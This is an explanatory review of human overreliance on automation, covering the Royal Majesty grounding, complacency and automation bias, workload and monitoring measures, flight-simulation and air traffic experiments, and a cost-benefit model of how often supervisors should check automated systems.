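# Overreliance on automation: the role of workload and monitoring, and the effect of adaptive cues

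## What overreliance on automation is and how it is measured

Overreliance on automation means depending on an automated system more than its performance warrants, so that its failures go uncorrected. It affects people who supervise a machine or take its advice, such as a pilot watching an autopilot, a driver in a car that steers itself, or a doctor reading a scan that software has already marked. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with equipment, have studied it for more than forty years. One long-standing explanation is that supervisors are too busy to watch the automation, and one proposed remedy is a warning that appears only when the person needs it.

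### The grounding of the Royal Majesty

On the night of June 10, 1995, the cruise ship Royal Majesty, bound from Bermuda to Boston with 1,509 people aboard, ran onto a shoal about ten miles east of Nantucket Island. Its officers thought they were 17 miles away. The grounding injured nobody, but damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), the problem began 52 minutes after departure, when the cable to the GPS antenna came loose. Without satellite data, the receiver switched to dead reckoning, which moved the last known position forward by the ship's speed and compass heading without allowing for wind or current. Wind and sea then pushed the ship slowly west-southwest, while the map on the bridge console still showed it within 200 metres of its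 planned track.

The receiver signaled the change with a one-second chirp, and from then on its small screen displayed DR, for dead reckoning, and SOL, meaning that it had no valid satellite position. But the screen was in the chart room behind the console, and the installer had not connected the external alarm. The manufacturer had not programmed the autopilot to read the "invalid" flag that the receiver attached to its data. The officers relied on a position-fix alarm, which compared the GPS position with the autopilot's own dead-reckoned position. Once the GPS was also dead reckoning from the same compass and speed log, the two positions would always match, so the alarm could not sound.

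Other sources would have exposed the error. Loran-C, a separate radio navigation system, showed the ship's true position at the grounding site. The officers plotted the ship's position on the chart every hour, but they took the coordinates from the GPS, so the plot repeated the error. The chief officer saw a radar target roughly when and where he expected the buoy at the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes. He did not confirm it by eye, and it was probably another buoy, marking a wreck. The second officer, who took the next watch, never saw the following buoy but told the master that he had, because he had "checked the GPS and was on track". When lookouts reported red lights to port and later blue and white water dead ahead, he acknowledged the reports but did nothing.

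The NTSB listed the watch officers' overreliance as a probable cause, along with poor training, faulty design and the second officer's failure to act on the signs. Several narrower terms describe what happened. *Complacency* is checking automation less often than some standard requires, so that a person misses its failures or catches them late. The standard here was the ordinary seamanship practice of comparing two independent sources of position. *Automation bias* is using an automated aid's output instead of seeking and weighing information oneself, as the chief officer did when he relied on the map to identify the buoy.

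Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. An *omission error* is a failure to act on a problem because the automation did not flag it. The officers, for example, saw no reason to doubt the GPS because the position-fix alarm stayed silent. A *commission error* is acting on wrong automated advice, such as holding a course because a false position makes it look correct. Complacency and automation bias clearly overlap in this case. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the experiments in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* and concluded that the two phenomena overlap, with attention playing the central part in both.

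People can also make the opposite mistake and neglect automation. In a 1997 review, Parasuraman and Riley called overreliance "misuse" and neglect "disuse", and they traced disuse largely to false alarms. Any remedy for overreliance has to avoid making people neglect the automation instead.

### Workload, monitoring load and boredom

The officers of the Royal Majesty were probably not too busy. The sea was calm, visibility was at least ten miles, and the autopilot was steering. The NTSB ruled out fatigue. The autopilot's operating manual included a warning that operators with little to do may fail to monitor the system. People often use the word "load" for three different conditions, which need to be distinguished here.

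*Workload* is the total demand that a person's current tasks make on attention and effort. High workload could cause missed failures because time spent on one task is not available for watching another. Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency when manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention, though the evidence comes mainly from laboratory flight tasks. Pilots' own accounts are consistent with this finding. *Nothing Can Go Wrong* (Gawron, 2019) describes Jones and Endsley's analysis of 143 incidents reported to the US Aviation Safety Reporting System. Failure to monitor was the major problem, and distraction by another task was the most frequent reason for it. These reports are recollections that researchers categorized afterwards, so they suggest a cause without testing it.

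*Monitoring load* is the part of workload that comes from watching automation and checking its output. It can rise while total workload falls. For example, an autopilot removes the work of steering but adds the work of watching the autopilot. Monitoring load can also lead someone with plenty of time to miss failures, if each check is a nuisance. The *checking burden* is the time and effort one check takes, plus the work neglected during it. On the Royal Majesty, an officer had to leave the console for the chart room to compare the GPS with the Loran-C.

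A questionnaire study gives some support for treating monitoring separately from workload in general. In *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues (2019) asked 475 online respondents about their attitudes to automation. The answers fell into two groups, views on using automation to ease one's workload and views on how closely one should monitor it. The respondents then said how often they would check the automation in imagined high-workload situations. Only the views on monitoring were significantly related to those answers, with an absolute correlation of 0.42. These are stated intentions, and people may well behave differently when they are busy.

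Operators with too little to do can get bored, let their attention wander and miss failures. The evidence Gawron reports for this is suggestive at best. Prinzel and colleagues had 40 students monitor an automated system for failures while managing fuel and tracking a target by hand. Students who scored high on a questionnaire of "complacency potential" missed more failures, and those scores correlated at about 0.60 with proneness to boredom. But the same students did worse at tracking, which was not automated, so the questionnaire may have picked out people who were less attentive in general. The students also had three tasks to do at once, unlike an officer on a quiet night watch.

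Whether a person is overloaded or bored matters for design because the remedies conflict. Reducing the workload should help an overloaded person but could make things worse for a bored one. A warning gives a bored person a reason to look, but it adds to an overloaded person's workload.

Workload is only one of several possible explanations. *Reliability* is the share of cases in which the automation is correct, and the GPS had worked well on the ship for three and a half years. *Trust calibration* is the match between a person's trust in a system and how well the system performs. The officers' trust was appropriate to the GPS's past performance but badly wrong once the receiver had a loose cable. Training may have mattered as much. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1997), a letter to the cruise industry's association, points out that the second officer had learned the system by reading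 manuals and using it under supervision in routine conditions, and so probably had very little practice with malfunctions.

### Measures of overreliance

The most direct measure of overreliance is the detection rate. An experimenter makes the automation fail at chosen moments and counts how many failures each person catches. Because some faults are hard for anyone to see, the rate must be compared with a manual baseline, which is how many of the same faults people catch when they do the task by hand. In a hypothetical case where people catch 80 percent by hand and 50 percent with the automation running, the automation has lowered detection by 30 percentage points. The comparison cannot show why people missed the failures. A person may never have looked, may have looked and not noticed, or may have noticed and trusted the automation anyway. Highly reliable automation also fails rarely, so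 a realistic experiment yields only one or two failures per person, which is too few for a good estimate.

For aids that give advice, researchers measure commission errors by counting how often people agree with wrong advice. This measure too needs a baseline, since some people would have made the same mistake unaided. Researchers also need to count how often people agree with correct advice, because a cue that makes people reject all advice will reduce agreement with wrong advice but replace overreliance with disuse.

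A related measure is whether people leave the automation switched on. In experiments by Victor Riley that Gawron summarises, students could hand over a simple sorting task to an automated aid. About 35 percent did so under normal conditions and 50 percent under high workload. When Riley repeated the work with pilots, a third of them kept using the aid throughout a period when it was failing. Continuing to use a failing aid is at least a sign of overreliance, but greater use under high workload is not by itself a sign of it, because handing work to a machine when busy may be sensible.

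Eye tracking measures checking more directly, by recording how often and how long a person looks at the display that shows what the automation is doing. Merritt and colleagues cite several studies in which operators who missed failures had looked at that part of the screen less than operators who caught them. Eye tracking also provides data whether or not anything fails. But a person can look at a display without taking in what it shows. The Royal Majesty's officers read coordinates off the GPS receiver for their hourly plots, and an eye tracker would have recorded these readings as regular checks. Yet all of them testified that they had not seen the letters DR and SOL on the same small screen.

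### Measures of workload

The usual measure of workload is a questionnaire, the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX). Hart and Staveland, in *Development of NASA-TLX (Task Load Index)*, drew on ratings of ten workload-related factors from 16 experiments, which ranged from simple mental tasks to aircraft simulation. The final scale has six parts: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, performance, effort and frustration. In the original version, a person rates each part from 0 to 100 and then, for each of the 15 possible pairs, picks the part that contributed more to the workload. A part's weight is the number of times it is picked. The overall score is the sum of each part's rating times its weight, divided by 15.

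According to Babaei and Dingler, questionnaires are the most common measure of workload because they are easy to use and look plausible. However, people normally answer after the task is over, so the average can hide a brief peak. The overall score also does not separate monitoring load from other sources of workload, and a low score may come from a comfortable operator or a bored one. De Waard and Lewis-Evans (2014), in *Self-report scales alone cannot capture mental workload*, add that mental workload has no standard unit. They compare it with lifting an object, where the force required can be measured but the difficulty depends on the person's fitness and training.

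A secondary task measures spare capacity. The participant does the main job and also, for example, presses a button whenever a light comes on. Slower presses imply that the main job is taking up more attention. But the button task also competes for attention with the main job, so in a study of missed automation failures it may help cause the misses that the experimenter wants to explain.

Physiological measures such as heart rate and pupil size avoid this, and they can be recorded continuously without interrupting anyone. But they also respond to things other than workload: pupil size changes with the light, and heart rate rises with alarm as well as effort. Because no single measure is conclusive, a claim that a cue added no workload is much stronger when two different kinds of measure support it.

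### The dispute over "complacency"

Some researchers would rather drop the word "complacency". In *Human factors and folk models*, Dekker and Hollnagel (2004) used it as their main example of a folk model, an everyday notion presented as a scientific one. They objected that it replaces one label with another without breaking the problem into measurable parts, that no observation could prove it wrong, and that people apply it to situations it was never meant to cover. Existing definitions lend weight to the first objection. SKYbrary's aviation safety page *Complacency* lists overconfidence, self-satisfaction and a "low index of suspicion" among the phrases that writers have offered as equivalents.

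In 2008, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens replied, citing a large body of experiments, that researchers can measure such constructs through behaviour, physiology and ratings, and can put them to tests they might fail. They defended mental workload, trust in automation and situation awareness, which is a person's grasp of what is going on around them. They did not defend complacency, the original example, so the criticism of it remains largely unanswered.

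Dekker (2015), in *The danger of losing situation awareness*, renewed his criticism with John Flach's argument that such explanations are circular. Investigators say that an operator lost situation awareness because of complacency, then cite the loss as evidence of the complacency. Dekker also objects on moral grounds that these laboratory terms are used in accident reports and courtrooms to blame people for poorly designed equipment. In a passage from 2000 quoted in Aerossurance's *Complacency*, Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki had similarly complained that calling behaviour complacent blames the operator for failing to detect signals. The wider debate continues, with *Human factors and ergonomics* (2025) defending the validity of the field's constructs against a 2024 critique by de Winter and Eisma.

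Inferring complacency from a missed failure alone is circular. That objection has much less force against a definition based on checking, because researchers can count checks without knowing whether the person caught the failure. But a finding of complacency is then only as sound as the standard for how much checking is enough. SKYbrary notes that it is very difficult to say exactly how often a supervisor should sample a given instrument, and it can be rational to check a very reliable system only rarely. Researchers who use the word "complacency" should therefore state the standard they applied.

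### Constant and adaptive cues

A *constant cue* is a warning, highlight or confidence display that is present all the time, or for every event of a given kind, such as the red line that a word processor draws under every word missing from its dictionary. An *adaptive cue* appears only when a rule or model indicates that the person needs it at that moment. Some cars sound an alert when a camera detects that the driver has looked away from the road for too long. The condition that makes an adaptive cue appear is its *trigger*. In the car, the trigger is looking away for too long. In other systems, it is an event that the person has missed or a pattern in how the person relies on the automation.

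The letters on the Royal Majesty's GPS receiver were a constant cue. They were correct for about 33 hours but were no use to the crew. The NTSB recommended another constant cue, an alarm that sounds until someone silences it. An adaptive alarm might have sounded only after the officers had gone an hour without comparing the GPS with the Loran-C. This would spare a careful crew the noise, but it would require equipment that can detect whether a comparison has been made, and the alarm could interrupt an officer during a more urgent task.

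Two questions remain for experiments. The first is whether load causes overreliance, so that people miss more automation failures when their total workload or monitoring load increases but reliability, trust, and the time and effort needed to check stay the same. The second is whether adaptive cues reduce errors without adding load, compared with both a constant cue and no cue.

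## How competing tasks draw attention away from automation

The argument that workload causes overreliance rests mostly on how people divide their attention. A person who supervises automation usually has other tasks to do by hand. Those tasks go wrong soon after they are neglected, while the automated task mostly runs well unwatched, so the person checks the automation less often. A failure may then start and end between two checks, or stay on the display unnoticed until it has done damage.

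If a fault shows on a gauge for ten seconds and anyone who looks in that time recognises it, a person who looks every ten seconds will catch every fault, but one who looks every 30 seconds will catch only a third of them. If looking less often explains missed failures, people should miss more of them when they have manual tasks to do, and eye tracking should show them looking less at the automation. Moving the automated display to where people are already looking should also solve the problem.

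### Three tasks at once

The best-known evidence comes from *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993). In two experiments, 40 people used a flight simulation on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. In the multi-task experiment, participants had three tasks in separate windows. They used a joystick to keep a drifting target in the centre of one window, and switched pumps on and off in another to hold two fuel tanks at a set level. The third window showed engine gauges, which a computer routine monitored for them.

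*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992), a technical report, describes a 24-person experiment with the same design. Participants monitored four gauges whose pointers normally wavered around the middle of the scale. Sixteen times in every ten minutes, at unpredictable moments, one pointer shifted away from the middle. When the automation worked, a red warning light came on and the computer corrected the fault in four seconds. When it failed, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice the pointer and press the right key before the fault cleared by itself. For some participants, the automation caught 14 of the 16 faults in every ten-minute block, a constant reliability of 87.5 percent, and for others it caught nine, or about 56 percent.

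In the 1993 study, participants who had three tasks and automation of constant reliability caught only 33 percent of the faults that the automation missed. Those whose automation alternated between high and low reliability did far better. When monitoring the engine was the only task, participants caught nearly all such faults, whatever the automation's reliability. But the single-task result came from a separate experiment with different participants, so people were not randomly assigned to one task or three. Differences between the two groups are unlikely to explain such a wide gap, though they may have affected its exact size.

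Before the automation came on in the multi-task experiment, participants practised all three tasks by hand for ten minutes. Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues report that they detected gauge faults at a high rate during this practice, even though they had to deal with every fault themselves. When the computer took over the gauges, participants had less to do, yet they detected fewer faults. A shortage of mental capacity cannot easily explain this drop. It seems more likely that the automation gave people a reason to spend their attention on the other tasks.

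The instructions also gave participants a reason to pay less attention to the automation. During practice, the experimenters asked for equal attention to all three tasks, but before the main sessions they told participants to focus on tracking and fuel while still supervising the automation and correcting whatever it missed. Some of the drop in detection may therefore come from following instructions. Paying less attention to the automation may also have been sensible, because with the better routine the computer caught 14 of 16 faults. A person who caught a third of the rest would bring the total to about 92 percent, which would be hard to match by hand.

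Relying on the automation is harder to defend for people with the less reliable routine. If they too caught only a third of what it missed, person and routine together would catch about 71 percent, so they had good reason to look harder. Yet detection did not differ significantly between the two levels of constant reliability. The groups were small, so the experiment could have missed a real difference, but there is no sign that people checked more when the routine was less reliable. When the experimenters shut the automation off for the last 20 minutes, detection in the constant-reliability group improved but stayed below that of people whose automation had varied in reliability.

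The same technical report describes a companion experiment that varied the competing work directly. Eighteen people did the three tasks by hand for ten minutes, then had a computer take over one of them for ten minutes, then did all three by hand again. A control group of six never had a task automated and did an unrelated single task in the middle ten minutes. When the computer took over tracking or fuel management, people spotted gauge faults faster. They also spotted slightly more of them, though this gain fell just short of statistical significance. Both gains faded as people practised. Because the same people worked with and without one of the competing tasks, this is a better test of cause than a comparison across experiments. However, participants monitored the gauges by hand, so the experiment shows competition for attention, not overreliance. Its only evidence on how people supervise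 automation is weaker. When asked afterwards about small deviations that the experimenters had planted in the automated task, people reported noticing 25 to 50 percent of them, depending on the task.

### A single failure, early or late

Real automation seldom fails twice in ten minutes. *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure* (Molloy and Parasuraman, 1996) therefore used a similar simulation in which the automation failed only once per session, either early or late. People who had to manage tracking and fuel as well as monitor the engine gauges were more likely to miss the failure than people who only monitored the gauges. They were also more likely to miss a late failure than an early one.

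The study corrected the main weakness of the 1993 work by comparing one task with several in a single experiment. Timing also had an effect, but the manual tasks were no harder at the end of the session than at the beginning, so something else must have caused the late misses. Attention may decline over time, or trust may grow the longer the automation runs without failing. The study cannot distinguish these explanations because each participant had only one failure to detect.

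### A radar task without separate manual work

Thackray and Touchstone (1989), in *A Comparison of Detection Efficiency on an Air Traffic Control Monitoring Task*, had already looked for the effect and mostly failed to find it. Forty students watched a simulated radar screen for two hours. Sixteen aircraft moved along two flight paths, each labeled with its altitude and speed. The hard part was spotting conflicts, in which two aircraft were at the same altitude on the same path. Half of the students had an aid that announced conflicts, but it silently missed two, one in the first half-hour and one near the end of the session. The aided students caught these two conflicts in 35 of 40 cases (87.5 percent), compared with 36 of 40 (90 percent) for the unaided students.

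One explanation is that the students had no separate manual task to draw their attention away. Their other work was to deal with each conflict they found and to watch for a faulty altitude transmitter, which showed up as three Xs in place of an aircraft's altitude. The Xs appeared in the same blocks of text as the altitudes, so looking for one meant looking at the other. By contrast, tracking a target in one window doesn't lead a person to look at a gauge in another.

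The two experiments differ in other ways that could matter as much. Thackray and Touchstone told the aided students that backing up the aid was an important part of their task, nearly the opposite of the instruction in the flight simulation. A conflict also stayed on the screen for 90 seconds instead of ten, so students could look rarely and still catch it. The response times suggest they did. Aided students took 28 seconds on average to find the early conflict, and unaided students took 14, a significant difference. With a ten-second limit, both groups would have missed many of the conflicts they detected.

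By the end of the session, the difference in speed had almost disappeared, at 26 seconds against 24, because the unaided students had slowed down rather than because the aided students had recovered. Every miss in either group came in the last half-hour, so the comparison of detection rates rests on 15 of 20 conflicts caught against 16 of 20. These numbers are too small to rule out a moderate effect. The experiment provides stronger evidence that the effect depends on circumstances than that it is absent from monitoring tasks without competing work.

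### Air traffic controllers and their eyes

Metzger and Parasuraman (2005), in *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, tested experienced, fully qualified air traffic controllers, who may take a simulated task more seriously than students do. The controllers used an aid that detected conflicts between aircraft in a simulation of Free Flight, in which pilots and controllers share decisions about an aircraft's route. When the aid worked reliably, the controllers performed better and their mental workload fell. In a second experiment, the aid was imperfect, and the controllers were better at detecting a particular conflict without it.

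The eye-tracking data fit the idea that people miss automation failures because competing tasks lead them to check the automated task too rarely. Controllers who missed the conflict had looked less at the part of the screen that would have revealed it than controllers who caught it. This is a correlation, since the researchers compared the eye movements of controllers grouped by whether they had caught the conflict. Controllers who looked less at the traffic may also have been tired or less careful in general.

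Rovira and Parasuraman (2007), in *Effects of Imperfect Automation Support on Air Traffic Controller (ATCO) Performance*, found that controllers performed significantly worse when the aid was imperfect, but found no differences in eye movements to the aircraft that were manoeuvring freely. If this finding holds up, controllers can perform worse with an imperfect aid without any visible change in where they look.

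The aid can itself be the competing task. In *The Use of Conflict Detection Tools in Air Traffic Management*, Lundberg, Johansson and colleagues (2014) studied cases from 2011 and 2012 in which aircraft over Sweden came closer together than the rules allow, even though the conflict detection tool had worked as designed. They suggest that examining the tool's alerts may add to controllers' monitoring load and leave them less time to search the screen for conflicts themselves. The suggestion is stronger for being based on real incidents, but Lundberg and colleagues offer it only as a possibility and describe the problem as far from resolved.

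### Failures in plain view

In the early flight simulations, the gauges sat at the edge of the display, away from the tracking window, so people may have missed faults only because their eyes were on the target. Duley and colleagues (1997) tested this by drawing the automated gauges over the tracking window, so that anyone following the target was also looking at the gauges. Singh and colleagues (1997), in *Automation-Induced Monitoring Inefficiency*, moved the automated task to the centre of the screen. Neither change solved the problem, and people still missed failures at or near the place they were looking.

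The results imply that a person can look at a display and still not monitor it, as happened with the GPS receiver on the Royal Majesty. If people missed faults only because they looked away between checks, overlaying the displays should have solved the problem, since in the arithmetic above someone who never looks away from the gauge catches every fault. Psychologists use the term inattentional blindness for failing to notice something in plain view because one's attention is on another task. A person following a target attends to its position, and a pointer drifting in the same few centimetres of screen is irrelevant to that task.

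The inference holds only if people can read the overlaid gauges when they monitor by hand, since otherwise clutter alone might explain the misses. The eye-movement findings still matter, because people can miss a failure either by looking at the display too little or by looking without attending to it. But if the inference holds, rearranging the screen, which is one of the easiest remedies for designers, may not be enough.

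### Expertise and practice

Experience does not seem to protect people from complacency. The 2010 review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* found it in experts as well as beginners, and concluded that simple practice cannot overcome it. Besides the controllers, the experts include private pilots qualified to fly by instruments, whom Galster and Parasuraman (2001) studied. This makes some sense if complacency comes from how people divide their attention, because experts have more skill at each task but also more experience of automation that works.

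Singh, Singh and Saha (2007), in *Monitoring Performance and Mental Workload in an Automated System*, tested the effect of practice on 80 people who were not pilots. All of them practiced the three flight tasks by hand for ten minutes. Half then trained with the automation for 30 minutes and half for 60, before an hour of testing. When the automation's reliability was constant at 87.5 percent, the short-training group detected 39 percent of its failures and the long-training group 42.5 percent. When reliability varied, both groups detected 59 percent. Neither difference was close to significant. Singh, Singh and Saha also cite an earlier experiment by Sharma and Singh in which extra practice on the manual version of the tasks did not help either.

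The extra half-hour of training improved fuel management and made participants faster at responding to the failures they detected, but it does not seem to have made them watch the gauges more. This is to be expected, since the experimenters had told them to pay attention only to tracking and fuel, apart from correcting the automation's failures. More or different practice might still help. The training lasted only an hour, and practice in which the automation usually works may teach people that they can leave it alone.

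Detection rates also varied widely between people. When the automation's reliability was constant, the average detection rate was about 41 percent with a standard deviation of about 36 percentage points, so some people must have caught most of the failures while others caught hardly any. The competing tasks therefore did not force everyone to neglect the automation.

Training people to manage their attention looks more promising, because it addresses how they divide their time between tasks. Metzger, Duley and colleagues (2000) tried variable-priority training, in which people practise several tasks while shifting emphasis among them. The results were mixed and do not show whether people can learn to keep watching automation that nearly always works.

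### Silent steering failures

Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues (2020) tested the effect of a different kind of load on drivers in *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures*. People supervised a simulated car that steered itself around a bend. During each 15-second trial, the steering developed a constant error without any alert, and the car began to drift towards the edge of the road. The drivers had to keep the car on the road and could take over the steering by pulling a paddle behind the wheel. In some blocks they also did a listening task, which occupied their minds but left their eyes free. They heard a stream of letters, pressed a button whenever they heard one of two targets, and kept a count of each.

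The researchers measured how much time remained, at the moment of takeover, before the car would have crossed the edge of the lane. The listening task cut this margin by about 0.1 seconds (95 percent interval 0.01 to 0.19) and probably made the timing about 10 percent more variable. Drivers doing the task also turned the wheel about 12 percent less than drivers who took over with the same margin but no listening task. But every takeover came while the car was still inside the lane, and the car left the road in only 0.25 percent of trials.

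The severity of the failure mattered much more than the load. For every extra second a slower drift allowed, drivers took over about 0.64 seconds later, so they gained only 0.36 seconds of margin. The same driver also responded quite differently from one trial to the next. A model that Mole and colleagues built to include this variation predicted high rates of unsafe outcomes in some plausible failures. When a sudden failure leaves little time, a tenth of a second could occasionally determine whether a slow response comes too late.

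One reason the effect was so much smaller than in the flight simulations is that the steering failed in every trial, though sometimes too slightly to need correcting, so the drivers had no chance to come to trust it. Another is that they had nothing else to look at. Mole and colleagues cite studies of silent failures in which a visual or hand-operated task slowed drivers down, and in one study led to more lane departures. They also cite a meta-analysis of takeovers requested by the car, in which purely auditory tasks made little difference. Whether the competing task needs vision seems to matter a good deal. This is compatible with the results for the overlaid gauges, because following a target uses visual attention even when the gauge is in the same place, whereas counting letters by ear does not.

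### What comparing one task with several proves

The experiments are good evidence that competing tasks cause people to miss automation failures. The 1993 gap is very wide, and the 1996 study found a difference in the same direction within a single experiment. However, they do not establish that workload is the reason. Adding tracking and fuel management to a monitoring task raises the workload, but it also gives people more places to look, and the tracking target drifts while they check the gauges. People also have more incentive to attend to the tracking, because poor tracking is visible at once, whereas a missed engine fault disappears after ten seconds without consequence. In the experiments by Parasuraman's group and by Singh, Singh and Saha, the instructions also gave priority to the manual tasks.

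Some evidence counts against total workload as the explanation for missed faults. People detected gauge faults well when they did all three tasks by hand, which was more work. Singh, Singh and Saha asked participants to rate their workload on the NASA-TLX before and after an hour of testing. The average rating fell slightly, from 61 to 59, although detection got worse over that hour when the automation's reliability was constant. An experiment with 120 people by Singh, Tiwari and Singh also found that high, constant reliability increased complacency while workload ratings fell. If overload were causing the misses, we would expect the ratings to rise or at least hold steady, though ratings before and after a session are a crude measure and people may have got used to the tasks.

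*Reduced Attention Allocation during Short Periods of Partially Automated Driving* notes that studies commonly find automation reduces the mental demands on drivers, yet drivers are often slow to take back control when they have to. Drivers may also pay less attention to the road when these demands are lower.

A cleaner experiment would make only the manual tasks harder, for example by making the target drift faster, and keep the number of tasks, the layout and the instructions the same. If people then missed more failures and looked at the automation less, that would be much stronger evidence that workload is the cause. If detection stayed the same, the explanation would have to be how people prioritize their tasks. Current evidence seems to favor priorities as the explanation for most of the effect. People put their manual tasks first, and they can do so with little apparent harm when the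 automation usually succeeds. If so, reducing manual work would reduce overreliance only if people turned the freed attention to the automation, and they may well give it to their remaining manual tasks.

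## How reliability and trust set the amount of checking

If people put their manual tasks first because the automation usually succeeds, how much they check it may depend more on their expectation of success than on the tasks themselves. They would then check it more if they trusted it less, however busy they were. A good test of this keeps the workload the same and changes only how the automation behaves.

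### Constant and variable reliability

In a 1993 multi-task flight-simulation experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, participants detected 33 percent of the faults that the automation missed when its reliability was constant, but 82 percent when its reliability alternated every ten minutes between 87.5 and about 56 percent. Workload cannot explain this gap, because everyone did the same manual tasks.

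In the 24-person experiment in Parasuraman and colleagues' 1992 technical report, monitoring did not differ significantly between the constant and variable groups in the first ten minutes, but it did in all 11 of the remaining ten-minute blocks. This is what we would expect if changes in reliability cause the difference, because nobody had experienced a change in the first ten minutes. The variable group monitored better, yet it did no worse at tracking or fuel management and responded to faults just as quickly. If participants had been using all their capacity, better monitoring should have made their manual work worse. A small loss could have gone unnoticed in so small an experiment, but people apparently had attention to spare.

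Average reliability does not explain the result either. The variable group did much better at detection than both constant groups, even though its automation corrected about 72 percent of faults overall, a rate between the two constant levels. If detection depended only on how often the automation failed, the variable group would have scored between the two constant groups.

Parasuraman and colleagues had predicted this pattern from the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea of "premature cognitive commitment", an attitude that people form when they first meet something and that grows stronger each time they meet it again in the same form. On this account, people make up their minds early about automation that behaves consistently, but have to stay open-minded about automation that keeps changing. The successful prediction supports this idea, but the experimenters did not measure attitudes, so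 other explanations remain possible. The effect was also much smaller in the later experiment by Singh, Singh and Saha, where variable reliability raised detection from about 41 percent to 59 percent.

Bagheri and Jamieson repeated the 1993 experiment in 2004 and added an eye tracker. Participants whose automation had constant, high reliability again detected the fewest faults. They also looked at the gauges significantly less than participants whose automation had constant low reliability or variable reliability. The gaze data are stronger evidence than the missed faults alone because they show that reliability affected the checking itself. They also suggest that the level of reliability matters, not just its consistency. In the earlier experiments, detection had not differed between the two constant levels.

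### When a check is worth its cost

Checking a reliable system less often is not necessarily a mistake. Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in 2000 that nobody can prove complacency without specifying how often an ideal supervisor would check. Even an ideal supervisor will miss some failures, because nobody can watch everything at once. Moray defined complacency as checking less often than the ideal, not as missing a failure. He called people who check more often than the ideal "sceptical" and those who match it "eutectic".

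A simple illustration with invented numbers shows how one might set the standard. Let *p* be the probability that the automation has failed, *M* the cost of missing a failure, and *c* the cost of a check. If a check always finds the failure, it is worth making when

*p* × *M* > *c*.

Suppose a miss loses 50 points and a check loses 1 point. If the probability of failure is 0.01, skipping the check loses 0.5 points on average, so skipping is better. If the probability is 0.03, skipping loses 1.5 points on average, so checking is better. The break-even probability is 0.02.

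Reliability affects *p* in this calculation, and workload affects *c*, because the cost of a check includes the work that a person neglects while making it. If the person in the example gets busier and a check now costs 2 points, the break-even probability rises to 0.04. At a failure probability of 0.03, the check is no longer worth making, even though the automation's reliability has not changed. But if the automation fails one time in five, even a check costing 5 points is worth making. The effect of workload therefore depends on reliability, so the two are not simply rival explanations. Extra work should change checking most when the person is close to the break-even point, and an experiment far from that point could find no effect of workload.

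This reasoning also fits the finding that people who only had to watch the gauges caught nearly all the faults, regardless of the automation's reliability. With nothing else to do, they could check a gauge with almost no effort. Checking can still take effort when a person has only one task, as when a doctor has to look up a drug interaction to verify a warning.

People do not know the true value of *p*, so they act on an estimate. Someone who believes that the probability of failure is 0.01 when it is 0.03 will skip checks that are worth making, even if they weigh the tradeoff perfectly. In this framework, poor trust calibration is largely a wrong estimate of *p*. If people can look at a display without taking it in, they may miss failures when they look and also have less reason to look. A check that finds only half of the failures has half the expected benefit, which is only 0.75 points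 at a failure probability of 0.03.

A person watching a continuous process has to decide how often to check. Suppose that failures begin at random at an average rate of λ per second, and that each one costs *h* points for every second it goes unnoticed. Someone who checks every *T* seconds pays *c*/*T* points per second for checking. A failure waits *T*/2 seconds on average before the next check, so delays cost another λ*hT*/2 points per second. The total is lowest when

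*T* = √(2*c*/λ*h*).

If a supervisor loses 1 point for each check and 2 points for each second a failure goes unnoticed, and a failure occurs every 1,000 seconds on average, the best interval between checks is about 32 seconds. If the automation improves so that it fails only once every 10,000 seconds on average, the best interval rises to 100 seconds, and the average delay in noticing a failure rises from 16 seconds to 50. Checking less often is the best response to the more reliable system, but an investigator who saw only the longer delays might conclude that the supervisor had become careless.

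This defence depends on how much a failure would cost, and it does little to excuse the officers of the Royal Majesty. Their GPS had worked for three and a half years, or about 30,000 hours. As a rough guess, suppose that it fails once in that time and that one failure in ten leads to a grounding costing $7 million. The expected loss would then be about $90 per four-hour watch. Comparing the GPS with the Loran-C once per watch would take a few minutes of an officer's time, worth perhaps $10. One failure is a poor basis for estimating a rate, but the estimated loss would have to be nine times too high before the check stopped being worthwhile.

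Bagheri and Jamieson tried to set a standard for checking in the flight simulation. In a pilot study, they had participants look at one task at fixed intervals, paced by a metronome, and measured how performance fell as the looks became less frequent. From the results, they fitted a curve for each task that scored the loss in performance from 0 for someone who looked constantly to 1 for someone who never looked. They then calculated the division of attention that minimized the total loss across the three tasks, which was to look at the gauges every 4.3 seconds, the tracking window every 1.5 seconds and the fuel display every 8.5 seconds. Nobody could quite achieve this, because people also have to look away from the screen to use the keyboard, so Bagheri and Jamieson treated it as a benchmark.

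The best strategy was almost the same at both levels of reliability, which seems to contradict the inequality. This happened because Bagheri and Jamieson measured the share of automation failures that a person missed, so missing both failures in a reliable ten-minute block counted as much as missing all seven in an unreliable one. If every missed failure counted equally, the best strategy would be to check the more reliable automation less often. Their measure suits an experiment in which participants learned that the three tasks were equally important, but an airline would probably care more about the number of missed faults. Whether people who seldom check a reliable system are complacent therefore depends partly on how one weights missed failures.

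By Bagheri and Jamieson's standard, participants who used automation with constant, high reliability looked least efficiently, but they became more efficient over time. Bagheri and Jamieson took this improvement as evidence against complacency, which should get worse as people gain experience of automation that works. The improvement is a good objection to the idea that growing trust steadily reduces checking. But people can improve and still check too little, so it does not rule out complacency in Moray's sense among these participants.

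### How people learn a system's reliability

*How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?* (Strickland, Farrell and colleagues, 2024) uses data from three earlier experiments with 260 students, 20 of whom the researchers excluded for apparent inattention. Participants classified ships on a maritime display, received advice from an automated aid, and then saw the correct answer. After each decision, they estimated the probability that the aid's next classification would be correct. In most conditions, the aid's reliability changed without warning. In one experiment, it fell from 90 percent to 70, 50 or 30 percent for 40 decisions and then recovered.

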